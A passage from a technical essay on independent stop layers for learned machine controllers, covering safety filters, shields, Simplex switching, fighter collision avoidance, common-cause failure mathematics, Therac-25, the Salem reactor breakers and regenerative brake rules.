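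| Distance to obstacle | *B* | Highest acceleration allowed | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 23.3 m | +4.0 m/s² | +2.0 m/s² |
| 30 m | 13.3 m | +1.0 m/s² | +1.0 m/s² |
| 20 m | 3.3 m | −2.0 m/s² | −2.0 m/s² |
| 16.7 m | 0 m | −3.0 m/s² | −3.0 m/s² |

The filter starts to limit this command at 33 metres, well before a Simplex monitor would switch, but intervenes more gently. Raising *κ* to 5 would delay the filter's first correction to 20 metres, after which the command would have to go from acceleration to full braking within about 3 metres.

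The guarantee again depends on the model. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 2 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop. At 20 metres the filter would still calculate a positive *B*, although no command could prevent a collision. Jäger and colleagues list other drawbacks. Limits on the motors or conflicting safety conditions can leave the filter with no acceptable command. Near the boundary, small changes in the state can turn the correction on and off rapidly, and this "chattering" wears out the actuators. For some machines, the calculation may not finish within the control step. A filter therefore still needs a plain stop as a backup for when it fails to produce a command.

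Mixing the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the safe controller as danger approaches, can fail because the commands can cancel out. If the learned controller steers left around a post and the safe controller steers right, an equal mixture sends the vehicle straight into it.

Finding a barrier function for a complicated machine is hard, so some researchers train a neural network to produce one, and then someone has to verify the network. Checking every combination of 100 values for each of six quantities would take a trillion checks. Henzinger and colleagues instead verify the network while the machine is running, checking only the states the machine could reach in the next few seconds. For a sound result, each check must finish before the next observation and cover the time a stop takes plus two observation intervals. If a stop takes 3.5 seconds and the monitor observes every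 0.1 seconds, it has to verify the next 3.7 seconds in less than 0.1 seconds. They tried the method on a simulated satellite rendezvous. On a busy street, the set of possible states 3.7 seconds ahead would be much larger and harder to predict.

### Shields

A shield works with a list of possible actions and blocks the ones that could lead to harm. Engineers calculate it in advance from a model with a finite number of states. They mark the unsafe states, then mark any state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeat the second step until it adds no more states. While the machine runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

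Suppose a robot moves along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step it can speed up by one cell per step, hold its speed or slow down by one, and it then moves at the new speed. If it is moving at 2 with no free cells ahead, every action hits the wall, so the first pass marks that state. A robot moving at 3 with two free cells ahead can avoid the wall on its next move only by slowing down, which takes it to the state just marked, so the second pass marks this state too. If the robot is moving at 2 with five free cells ahead, speeding up would leave it at speed 3 with two free cells, so the shield blocks that action but allows the other two.

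The learned controller can still choose any action the shield allows, and engineers can keep the shield on during training. But the number of states grows as quickly as in the barrier-function check, so designers have to simplify. If they use large cells, the shield must treat every state in a cell as equally dangerous, so it blocks many harmless actions.

| Method | Guarantee if the model is right | Model it needs | Main costs |
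|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | The safe controller can always recover the machine | The machine under the safe controller, and the worst command before the switch | Abrupt takeovers; early ones if the region is too small |
| Barrier-function filter | The machine never leaves the safe set | Equations for its response to any command | Chattering; sometimes no acceptable command |
| Shield | The machine never enters a marked state | A finite list of states, actions and possible results | Too many states, or a coarse model that blocks harmless actions |

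The Simplex switch is the best starting point for a layer whose only job is to stop a machine, because engineers only have to understand how the machine behaves during braking and in the moment before. A filter or shield makes more sense where stopping is dangerous or expensive.

### Taking over from a fighter pilot

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters. It can take over from a human pilot, rather than a learned controller, fly the aircraft away from the ground, and then return control. A pilot can lose consciousness in a tight turn or lose track of which way is up. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities come from flying a working aircraft into the ground.

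In the slides *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, Skoog, who managed the flight tests for NASA, describes how an automatic collision avoidance system for fighters works. A computer continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if, after a short delay, the autopilot rolled the wings level, pulled up at 5 g and climbed. It compares this path with a profile of the highest ground at each distance ahead, taken from a digital map. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, the autopilot takes over as soon as the predicted path touches the profile. The system therefore recalculates the edge of the recoverable region during the flight.

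The designers of the Air Force's collision avoidance system required it first to do no harm, then to avoid impeding the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, note that pilots can switch it off, so a system that interrupted low-level flying too often might save nobody.

To find out what counts as a nuisance, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. Lyons and colleagues call the interval between that point and the last possible recovery the "nuisance budget". The designers measured it in time because height alone is a poor measure of danger. At 1,000 feet, an aircraft descending at 50 feet per second is 20 seconds from the ground, while one descending at 800 feet per second is just over one second away.

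A more forceful recovery allows a later takeover. By a rough calculation, an aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s loses about 470 metres of height in a 5-g pull-up and 930 metres in a 3-g one. The 3-g pull-up would have to start about two and a half seconds earlier, when many pilots would still consider themselves in control. Similarly, stronger brakes on a robot reduce false stops because the monitor can wait longer before intervening.

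The test crews began with dives that left at least four seconds to recover by hand if the system did nothing. They then reduced this margin in steps to no less than 1.5 seconds. In *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's *Airman* magazine, Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli arm said it had saved at least that many when she announced in December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would get the system. An undated Air Force Research Laboratory page gives lower totals of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, perhaps because it is older.

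Calling an event a save means judging what would otherwise have happened. Shapiro describes a case in which a student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g and the aircraft fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, watching from another F-16, could not tell whether the student or the system had recovered it until they reviewed the cockpit recording. In what appears to be the same incident, Lockheed Martin adds that the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder. The EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the software with three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one.

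These totals also leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Even so, a dozen recovered aircraft is much stronger evidence than a simulation. The Air Force has since added the system to the F-35, and the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

Designers of learned controllers should be careful about copying the Air Force's priorities. Fighter pilots sometimes have to fly within seconds of the ground, but a delivery robot has no such reason to drive within a fraction of a second of a wall. Its stop layer can rank preventing collisions above avoiding interference, though still below doing no harm. Auto GCAS also appears to assume that the aircraft keeps its present motion during the delay, rather than that the pilot does the worst possible thing. A worst-case assumption might constantly interrupt low flying.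 For a learned controller, however, that assumption is safer, and cutting motor power quickly makes it less intrusive.

Nuisance takeovers also matter for safety filters. In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) design a filter for the same task and argue that earlier research paid too little attention to these takeovers.

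### NVIDIA's two driving systems

NVIDIA has applied a similar idea to cars. In January 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a car that runs two complete driving software stacks side by side. One is an end-to-end model, a neural network that turns camera images into a planned path. The other is a conventional stack, which handles perception, prediction and planning in separate steps and is easier for engineers to trace. The end-to-end model drives when an evaluator rates the situation as within the model's ability, and the conventional stack drives otherwise.

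This backup can keep the car moving through traffic, so a handover doesn't have to leave it stopped in a fast lane. But it is far more complicated than a brake, and a conventional stack usually relies on neural networks for perception too. If both stacks misread the same camera image, the handover achieves little.

The evaluator's rule, as Huang described it, also differs from a Simplex switching rule because it depends on the system's confidence that the model can handle the situation, whereas a Simplex monitor checks whether the backup could still recover the car. A neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong output, as when it classifies a white trailer as open sky. A monitor that compared the measured distance to the trailer with the car's stopping distance would still brake.

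## Calculating what a second, independent layer is worth

A stop layer matters only when the learned controller fails, so its worth depends on how often it works on those occasions. Engineers rate a protective system by its probability of failure on demand, where a demand is any occasion when the machine has to stop. Suppose a learned controller fails to stop the machine on 1 demand in 100, and the stop layer behind it also fails on 1 in 100. These figures alone don't determine how often both fail, which could be anywhere from never, if the layer works every time the controller doesn't, to 1 demand in 100, if they always fail on the same demands.

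### When the probabilities multiply

For any controller and stop layer, the general rule is:

P(both fail) = P(controller fails) × P(layer fails, given that the controller has failed)

If the controller's failure doesn't change the probability that the layer fails, the two failures are independent, and the last term is the layer's own probability of failure. The pair then fails on 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent.

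Independent failure is plausible for parts that wear out separately, such as a brake pad and a motor winding. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that engineers generally accept independence for physical wear, but that it does not automatically hold for software. A program fails because of a mistake in its design, and two designers can make mistakes that cause both their programs to fail on the same demand.

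Two layers can also fail together because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that one demand in ten occurs in fog, which affects both layers, and that within each kind of weather the layers fail independently.

| | Clear weather (90% of demands) | Fog (10% of demands) | All demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer fails | 0.1% | 9.1% | 1% |
| Both fail | 0.0001% | 0.83% | 0.083% |

The pair fails on 8.3 demands in 10,000, eight times as often as multiplication predicts, although the layers share no parts. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula:

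P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average failure probabilities, and each *θ* is the chance that a layer fails on a particular demand. The covariance measures how far the same demands are difficult for both layers. In the example, multiplying *p*₁ by *p*₂ gives 1 failure per 10,000 demands, and the covariance adds another 7.3. The overlap may grow as a learned controller improves, if training removes its easy failures and leaves those on demands where the stop layer also fails.

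The covariance can be negative. Suppose the controller's camera works poorly in the dark and the layer's lidar works poorly in fog, each condition accounts for a tenth of demands, and the two never coincide. With the same failure rates as before, the pair fails on 0.19 demands in 10,000, fewer than if their failures were independent. Choosing sensors with different weaknesses can therefore be more useful than buying a better version of the same sensor.

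### The beta factor

In practice, designers rarely know the covariance. A common substitute is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction *β* of each channel's failures come from common causes that disable both channels. (A channel is one complete path from sensor to brake.) If each channel fails with probability *p*, then:

P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 5 per cent, common causes contribute 0.0005 to the pair's probability of failure on demand, and coincidences between separate failures contribute 0.00009. The pair fails on about 5.9 demands in 10,000, compared with 1 if the layers failed independently. The table gives failures per 10,000 demands for other values.

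| *β* | Each channel fails 1 in 100 | Each channel fails 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 20.6 | 2.0 |

However good the channels are, the second one can't reduce failures by more than a factor of about 1/*β*, which is 20 when *β* is 5 per cent. Adding a third channel that the same common causes disable would only lower the 5.9 to 5.0. Halving *β* would lower it to 3.5, so a designer with money for one improvement should usually spend it on separating the two existing channels.

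The model's weakness is that *β* usually comes from judgement. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, includes a scoring method that gives credit for separation and diversity and produces values from about 0.5 to 10 per cent. The scores are based on experience with conventional equipment. Nobody has a comparable record for a neural network paired with a hand-written monitor, so a designer should try several values and check whether the conclusion still holds.

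### Programs written by different people

Having different people write the software for each channel might reduce common causes of failure. In the 1980s, supporters of N-version programming proposed running several separately written versions of a program and accepting the majority's answer. They estimated reliability by assuming that the versions would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 and reported the results in a 1986 journal paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all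 the versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, when only about 126 such cases would be expected if the versions failed independently. Eight versions failed at once on two of the cases. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, too large to be explained by chance, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

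About half of the faults the researchers found affected more than one version. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and some students did this by calculating the angle the points made. They allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 failures coincided with failures of the first. Neither shared teaching nor inexperience explained the mistakes. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every common fault involved versions from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

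A second version would still have helped. The published counts imply that a version picked at random failed on about 700 cases in a million, while two picked at random both failed on about 13. That is a 54-fold improvement, compared with about 1,900-fold if the versions had failed independently. The benefit varied widely between pairs. Version 20 failed on all 323 of the cases that version 8 failed on, so adding it as a backup would have prevented none of version 8's failures.

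The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method criticised the paper, and the pair responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to show that separate authorship does not justify multiplying failure probabilities.

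Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates the most demanding systems need. The question of independence is practical again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. Versions from a single language model probably share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students, so a designer should measure how often they fail together before relying on them.

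### A second channel that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two channels fail independently. It works when one channel is so simple that it may have no design faults. They call such a channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel would never fail to act on a demand, however long it stayed in service.

The idea grew out of one author's work in the early 1990s on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of the reactor's two protection systems can shut it down. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it was faultless, so its assessors required only that it fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less.

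Let *p* be the chance that the main channel fails on a demand, and *q* the chance that the simple channel is imperfect. There are four possible combinations:

| | Simple channel perfect | Simple channel imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Main channel works | Safe | Safe |
| Main channel fails | Safe | Assume that the system fails |

The system can therefore fail only if the main channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple channel contains a fault is a fixed fact about its design, the same for every demand, so it reveals nothing about whether the main channel will fail on the next one. The two probabilities multiply:

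P(system fails) ≤ *pq*

The argument doesn't require estimating a covariance, but it makes the harsh assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the main one does. A real layer with a small fault would usually do better.

Assessors don't know *p* and *q* exactly, and their doubts about the two can be linked. If the main channel fails in testing, for example, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood what the system was for, and the simple channel's developers may have made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby put all such worries into one extra term, *C*, the probability that something defeats both channels:

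P(system fails) ≤ *C* + *pq*

They suggest plausible values of 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for *p* and 1 in 100 for *q*, so the total, *C* + *pq*, is 2 in 100,000. If better engineering reduced both *p* and *q* to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but *C* would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a figure lower than 1 in 100,000 for common causes.

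### What the bound assumes

The formula assumes that either channel can bring the machine to the safe state, so the stop layer must be able to stop it even while the learned controller is driving it forward.

The simple channel must also be perfect for every demand in the calculation. The geometric proof behind the lidar detector in Perception Simplex covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away. If the demands include pedestrians who step into the road, the detector may be imperfect for them even if its code has no faults. Then *q* is 1, and the detector does not lower the bound. The designer can divide the demands, using the bound for stationary obstacles and finding separate evidence for the rest.

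Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures, which they consider better understood and easy to add. For a brake they matter, because a flawless design can still have worn pads. If *h* is the chance that the layer's hardware fails on a demand, independently of the main channel, the bound becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + *p*(*q* + *h*)

If *h* is 1 in 100, the total rises from 2 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The value of *h* depends largely on how often someone tests the brake.

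Estimating *p* takes a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that the main channel fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 random demands without a failure, in the same mix as real operation. For 1 in 10,000 they need about 30,000, which Littlewood and Rushby regard as roughly the practical limit. Evidence for *q* comes instead from simplicity, careful review and mathematical proof. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but they admit that nobody has experience of assigning such a number. If the final assessment finds even one fault in the simple channel, engineers can no longer claim it is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would replace the whole channel rather than patch it.

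At this value of *q*, engineers who designed 100 different stop layers would expect one to contain a fault. But a company that installs one design in 10,000 robots will have either no faulty layers or the same fault in all of them. The figure of 2 in 100,000 is an average over these two possibilities.

### Why this favours a non-learned layer

Nobody expects a neural network that recognises obstacles to be right on every possible image. Its chance of being imperfect is close to 1, so adding it as a second channel barely lowers the bound. Two learned channels may still be much safer than one, but the designer has to estimate how much their failures overlap, which is difficult for the same reasons as with Knight and Leveson's versions. A rule that compares a measured distance with a braking distance is short enough for engineers to check completely. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling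 the probability of failure on demand*, extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which suits designers who can't defend a claim of complete perfection.

The bound is also useful if the learned controller is much worse than its tests suggested. Even if it failed on every demand (*p* = 1), the chance of a system failure would be at most about *q* + *h*, or 2 in 100 in the example.

A learned model's confidence in its own output cannot replace the simple channel. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) argues that this confidence shares every blind spot of the model it is supposed to judge. The paper comes from a company that sells the alternative and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound. In the terms used here, the model's confidence is a second channel with the same difficult demands as the first.

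### The price in unnecessary stops

A second channel that can stop the machine can also stop it when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add up the costs of both kinds of failure. In simplified form, the expected loss per year is:

*c*₁*d*(*C* + *pq*) + *c*₂*f*

Here *d* is the number of demands per year, *c*₁ the cost of a missed stop, *f* the number of unnecessary stops per year and *c*₂ the cost of each.

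Suppose a delivery robot meets 10 demands a year and a missed stop costs £1 million on average, including injuries. If the main channel works alone and fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the expected loss from missed stops is £10,000 a year. Adding a simple second channel reduces this to £200, using the earlier figures without hardware failures. If each unnecessary stop costs £50, it would take 196 of them a year, more than one every two days, to cancel the benefit. For a car on a motorway, an unnecessary stop can itself cause a crash, so *c*₂ is far larger and many fewer unnecessary stops would cancel the benefit.

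Littlewood and Rushby also multiply the simple channel's false-stop rate by the probability that the channel is imperfect, because a perfect channel would never stop without reason. Designers of stop layers should not lower their estimates this way, because a layer with cautious rules makes some unnecessary stops even when it works as intended.

### Therac-25: an interlock left out

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays, comes close to a natural experiment on removing a second layer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that an earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to enforce safe operation. The manufacturer, AECL, chose not to duplicate all of these protections in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Between June 1985 and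 January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died.

The Therac-20's software had related faults, which nobody recognised until after the Therac-25 accidents. These faults had injured no one because the Therac-20 still had its hardware interlocks.

The comparison between the Therac-20 and the Therac-25 is good evidence that a simple, separate layer can make a dangerous software fault harmless. It doesn't give a value for *β* or *q*, because the machines differed in other ways, their software was related but not identical, and an estimate would require a count of how often the Therac-20's interlocks acted. It is also weak evidence about learned software, since one programmer wrote the Therac-25's code by hand.

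By preventing injuries, the interlocks also kept the faults from attracting attention, and AECL reused some of the Therac-20's routines in a machine with less protection. The company's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know about the reuse. A stop layer that intervenes unnoticed can likewise make a learned controller look safer than it is, so the layer should record every intervention, and engineers should investigate each one before they run the controller with less protection.

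In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL had also estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy. It gave 1 in 100 billion without explaining the figure. The analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. This is like setting *C* and *q* to zero in the bound above and estimating only hardware failures. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, AECL told the hospital that an overdose was impossible, and the same machine overdosed another patient three weeks after the first.

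A later *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* called for ten hardware changes, most importantly interlocks. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson's *The Therac-25* observed that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls them. A designer who counts a relay as an independent layer should therefore check whether software controls it.

### Salem: two breakers, one cause

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, the second layer failed along with the first. On 25 February 1983, Unit 1 was starting up when the water in a steam generator fell too low, and the protection system signalled for a shutdown. The power that held the control rods out of the reactor core passed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would have dropped the rods. Neither opened, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later, according to *LER No. 272/83-011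 and -012*, an analysis for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Both breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier. That time an operator tripped the reactor about three seconds after the automatic signal, and nobody noticed that the automatic shutdown had not worked.

Each breaker had an undervoltage device that was supposed to release a latch when the protection system cut the device's current. The design was fail-safe against a loss of power but not against a stuck latch. NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* attributes the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The manual control worked because it also sent current to a shunt coil, a separate device that needed power to open the same breaker.

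The NRC's analysis gives the first breaker a failure probability of 0.0015, and the second a probability of 0.19 once the first has failed. Both therefore fail on about 2.8 demands in 10,000. Assuming the breakers failed independently would have given 2.3 in a million, about 127 times less. The beta factor *β* is about 19 per cent, far above the 5 per cent in the earlier example. The two breakers were identical and maintained by the same people.

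The problem went beyond Salem. NRC's *Failures of the Undervoltage, Trip Function of Reactor Trip System Breakers* (1983) reports that seven of the 28 plants with this type of breaker had not followed the manufacturer's maintenance advice. A breaker of another type, which should open within a tenth of a second, took 10.3 seconds to open in one test at Maine Yankee.

In 1984 the NRC adopted a diversity rule, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*. (A scram is an emergency shutdown of a reactor.) The requirements depend on the type of reactor:

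- All pressurised-water reactors need separate equipment to start the emergency feedwater and shut off the turbine if a scram fails.
- Those from Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox also need a second scram system.
- Boiling-water reactors need a second way to trigger the insertion of the control rods.

In each case the added equipment must be diverse and independent from the existing trip system, all the way from the sensor's output to the final device. The requirement starts at the sensor's output, so it does not rule out a shared sensor. It also doesn't require a second scram system for Westinghouse reactors, including Salem's. Those plants instead had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt coils, so that it operated both devices on each breaker.

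The NRC interpreted "diverse" strictly. When the Brunswick plant installed a backup with trip units similar to those in the main system, its owner argued that the backup was diverse because it worked by switching power on rather than off. The NRC insisted on different trip units and later rejected an industry appeal.

It is less clear that diversity was the right remedy. In the NRC's *ACRS Meeting Minutes of the Electrical Systems Subcommittee Meeting* (1983), the chairman, W. Kerr, asked how a second scram system would solve poor maintenance and poor management. The staff replied that it would address one aspect of the problem and that other programmes would deal with maintenance. Kerr had a point, because technicians who neglect one kind of breaker may neglect another. But using different equipment at least makes it less likely that both will stick around the same time.

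Salem shows that two fail-safe devices in series can fail together and that a device with a different mechanism can work when they don't, but not how often this happens. The second failure, three days after the first, adds little evidence because the same latches were probably still sticking. The 0.19 is a model assumption, not a frequency measured at Salem.

### Separation in the process industries

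Refineries and chemical plants face the same choice between sharing and separating equipment, and many follow IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems. It distinguishes the basic process control system, which runs the plant from minute to minute, from the safety system, which shuts the plant down. The control system must be separate and independent enough that it can't compromise the safety system, and designers must assess whether a single cause could make both layers fail.

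The rule on shared devices is especially useful for a stop layer. Suppose one valve both regulates the flow into a tank and shuts it off in an emergency. If the valve sticks open, it causes an overflow and disables the protection against it. The standard allows such sharing only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. A robot that relies on its drive motor for emergency braking has the same problem, because a fault in the motor's electronics can both make the robot run away and disable its brake.

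IEC 61511 also limits the credit for ordinary control systems, meaning those that do not meet its requirements for safety systems. Designers can count such a system as reducing a risk by at most a factor of 10, and they cannot assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running.

A learned controller would belong on the ordinary control side of this division. Applying the cap means setting *p* to 0.1, whatever the controller achieved in testing. With *q* and *h* both at 1 in 100, the bound on system failure rises from 3 in 100,000 demands to about 2 in 1,000. Even thousands of passed tests support a lower *p* only if the demands in service resemble the ones in testing. Until the designer has evidence of that, the cap is a sensible starting point, and the stop layer has to supply most of the safety.

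### What two layers may share

Two layers drawn as separate boxes in a diagram can still depend on the same component, and shared sensor processing is easy to overlook. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for filtering false spikes out of airflow measurements. Duplicating everything downstream of such a filter doesn't protect against its errors if both channels use its output.

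A shared clock is even harder to notice. Many machines have a watchdog timer, which shuts the machine down if the controller stops sending signals. If the timer counts pulses from the controller's clock and that clock fails, the controller freezes, but the timer stops too and never shuts the machine down.

Two layers can even be designed around the same mistaken idea. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one in charge, which had been judged the healthier, could not send commands. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a flawed idea of how to judge a computer's health. A stop layer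 should never have to wait for the main controller to be declared faulty.

Specifications need particular care because Leveson and Turner found that most computer-related accidents come from requirements errors, such as omissions, rather than coding mistakes. If engineers derive both layers from the same document, an omission in it affects both. They can reduce this risk by deriving the stop layer's requirements, such as "the robot must not move while someone is touching it", directly from the possible accidents, without consulting the controller's specification.

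The checklist below can help a designer choose *β* or *C*. Each shared item the designer can't remove is a reason to use a higher value.

| Shared item | How it can defeat both layers | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A dead overhead line disabled two electric brakes on London's trolleybuses | Does the brake come on if every supply on the machine fails? |
| Clock | A stopped clock freezes the controller and its watchdog | Does the watchdog have its own clock? |
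| Sensor | Fog blinds a lidar that both layers use | Which conditions impair both layers' sensors at once? |
| Software | Two copies of a neural network misread the same image | Do the layers have any code, model, training data or operating system in common? |
| Maintainer | Poor maintenance made both of Salem's breakers stick | Could one person repeat a mistake on both layers in the same visit? |
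| Specification | A flawed test of computer health blocked the A340's separate fuel warning | Did someone derive the stop layer's requirements separately from the possible accidents? |

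## Joining two brakes to one pedal

Drivers of early trams and trains usually had a separate control for each brake. In a modern electric or hybrid car, the driver presses one pedal, and a computer divides the braking force between the motor and the friction brakes. The Amitron, a 1967 experimental electric car from American Motors, charged its battery whenever the driver pressed the brake pedal. In the 1990s, General Motors' EV1 became the first commercial car to combine the two brakes under electronic control, and hybrids such as the Toyota Prius made the arrangement common.

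With a single pedal, there is no mode switch like the one that probably misled the driver at Wädenswil, and no second brake to remember, as there was at Halifax. But both brakes now depend on the same computer, so one software mistake can weaken either or both.

### How blending works

The computer repeats the same calculation many times a second. Sensors measure how far or how hard the driver is pressing the pedal, and software converts this into a demanded braking force, *D*. The computer then works out how much of that force the motor can supply:

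*M* = min(*D*, *L*, *P*/*v*, *μN*)

Here *L* is the greatest braking force the motor can exert at the wheels, *P* the power the battery can accept, *v* the car's speed, *μ* the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and *N* the load on the driven wheels. The friction brakes make up the difference, *D* − *M*.

Suppose a 2,000 kg car is travelling at 72 km/h on a level road, and the driver asks for a deceleration of 3 m/s². This requires 6 kN of braking force throughout the stop. The motor can supply at most 4 kN, and the battery can accept at most 60 kW. The computer phases out the motor's braking as the car slows from 11 km/h to 4 km/h.

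| Speed | Motor | Friction brakes | Friction brakes, full battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h | 3.0 kN | 3.0 kN | 6.0 kN |
| 54 km/h | 4.0 kN | 2.0 kN | 6.0 kN |
| 11 km/h | 4.0 kN | 2.0 kN | 6.0 kN |
| 7 km/h | 2.0 kN | 4.0 kN | 6.0 kN |
| 4 km/h or less | 0 | 6.0 kN | 6.0 kN |

The car stops in 67 metres. The motor absorbs about 247 of the car's 400 kilojoules of kinetic energy, and the friction brakes turn the other 153 into heat. When the battery is full, *P* is zero, so the friction brakes absorb all 400 kilojoules, 2.6 times as much as before. The driver should feel no difference, because the total force is the same.

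During the low-speed handover, the friction force has to triple in about two-thirds of a second, rising exactly as fast as the motor's force falls. The software also needs an accurate estimate of how well the pads grip. If they grip a fifth less than estimated, as they might on a corroded disc, the total force is 5.6 kN at 54 km/h but only 4.8 kN at walking pace. The car then brakes more weakly just as the driver expects it to stop.

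Wheel slip requires a faster handover. On snow with a *μ* of 0.2, and with half the car's weight on the driven wheels, those wheels can transmit only about 2 kN. If the motor kept braking at 4 kN, they would lock. The car can't measure *μ* in advance, so it detects this limit only when a wheel starts to slip. The anti-lock braking system (ABS) then has to release and reapply the brake on each wheel separately. A single motor driving two wheels can't do that, so the computer usually turns off the motor's braking and stops the car with the friction brakes alone.

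### What the rules require

Most countries outside North America and China base their rules for car brakes on UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023). It treats a regenerative brake that responds to the brake pedal as part of the service brake, which is the brake used for ordinary stops. The motor may do all the braking in a gentle stop, but the friction brakes must stay connected and make up for any change in the motor's force. If the motor suddenly disconnects, the friction brakes must reach at least 75 per cent of the force needed to replace its braking within one second.

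Suppose the example car loses its motor braking at 54 km/h, and the friction brakes build up evenly to 75 per cent of the missing force over that second, then supply all of it. The car stops about 6 metres later than it otherwise would, which is enough to hit the car in front.

For cars with ABS, the regulation requires the ABS to control the electric brake too. The car must also pass its main braking test, a stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres, with no more help from the motor than the design guarantees. Testing with a full battery meets this condition, so in practice the friction brakes have to pass the test almost alone.

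Secondary braking is the braking that remains after a failure. The driver must still be able to stop the car with the same pedal, at an average deceleration of at least 2.44 m/s², or within about 168 metres from 100 km/h. For cars with regenerative brakes, testers also check what happens when the electric brake does nothing and when it sticks at its maximum braking force. Neither check covers a motor that drives the car forward, as the tram's motor did at Accrington.

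UNECE assumes that the service brake suffers only one failure at a time. It also allows the two brakes to share a pedal and a master cylinder, the part that pushes fluid towards the wheels, provided these are strong and easy to maintain. That is reasonable for a steel pedal, which engineers can build to withstand several times the force of any foot, but they can't give software a similar margin. For control electronics, the manufacturer has to give the testing body an analysis of possible failures and their effects, which can only cover failures that someone has thought of.

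Two other provisions are useful to the designer of a stop layer:

- A car can't meet the main requirements by relying on an automatic device that normally rests and could fail unnoticed. A stop layer is exactly this kind of device unless it tests itself or takes part in ordinary stops.
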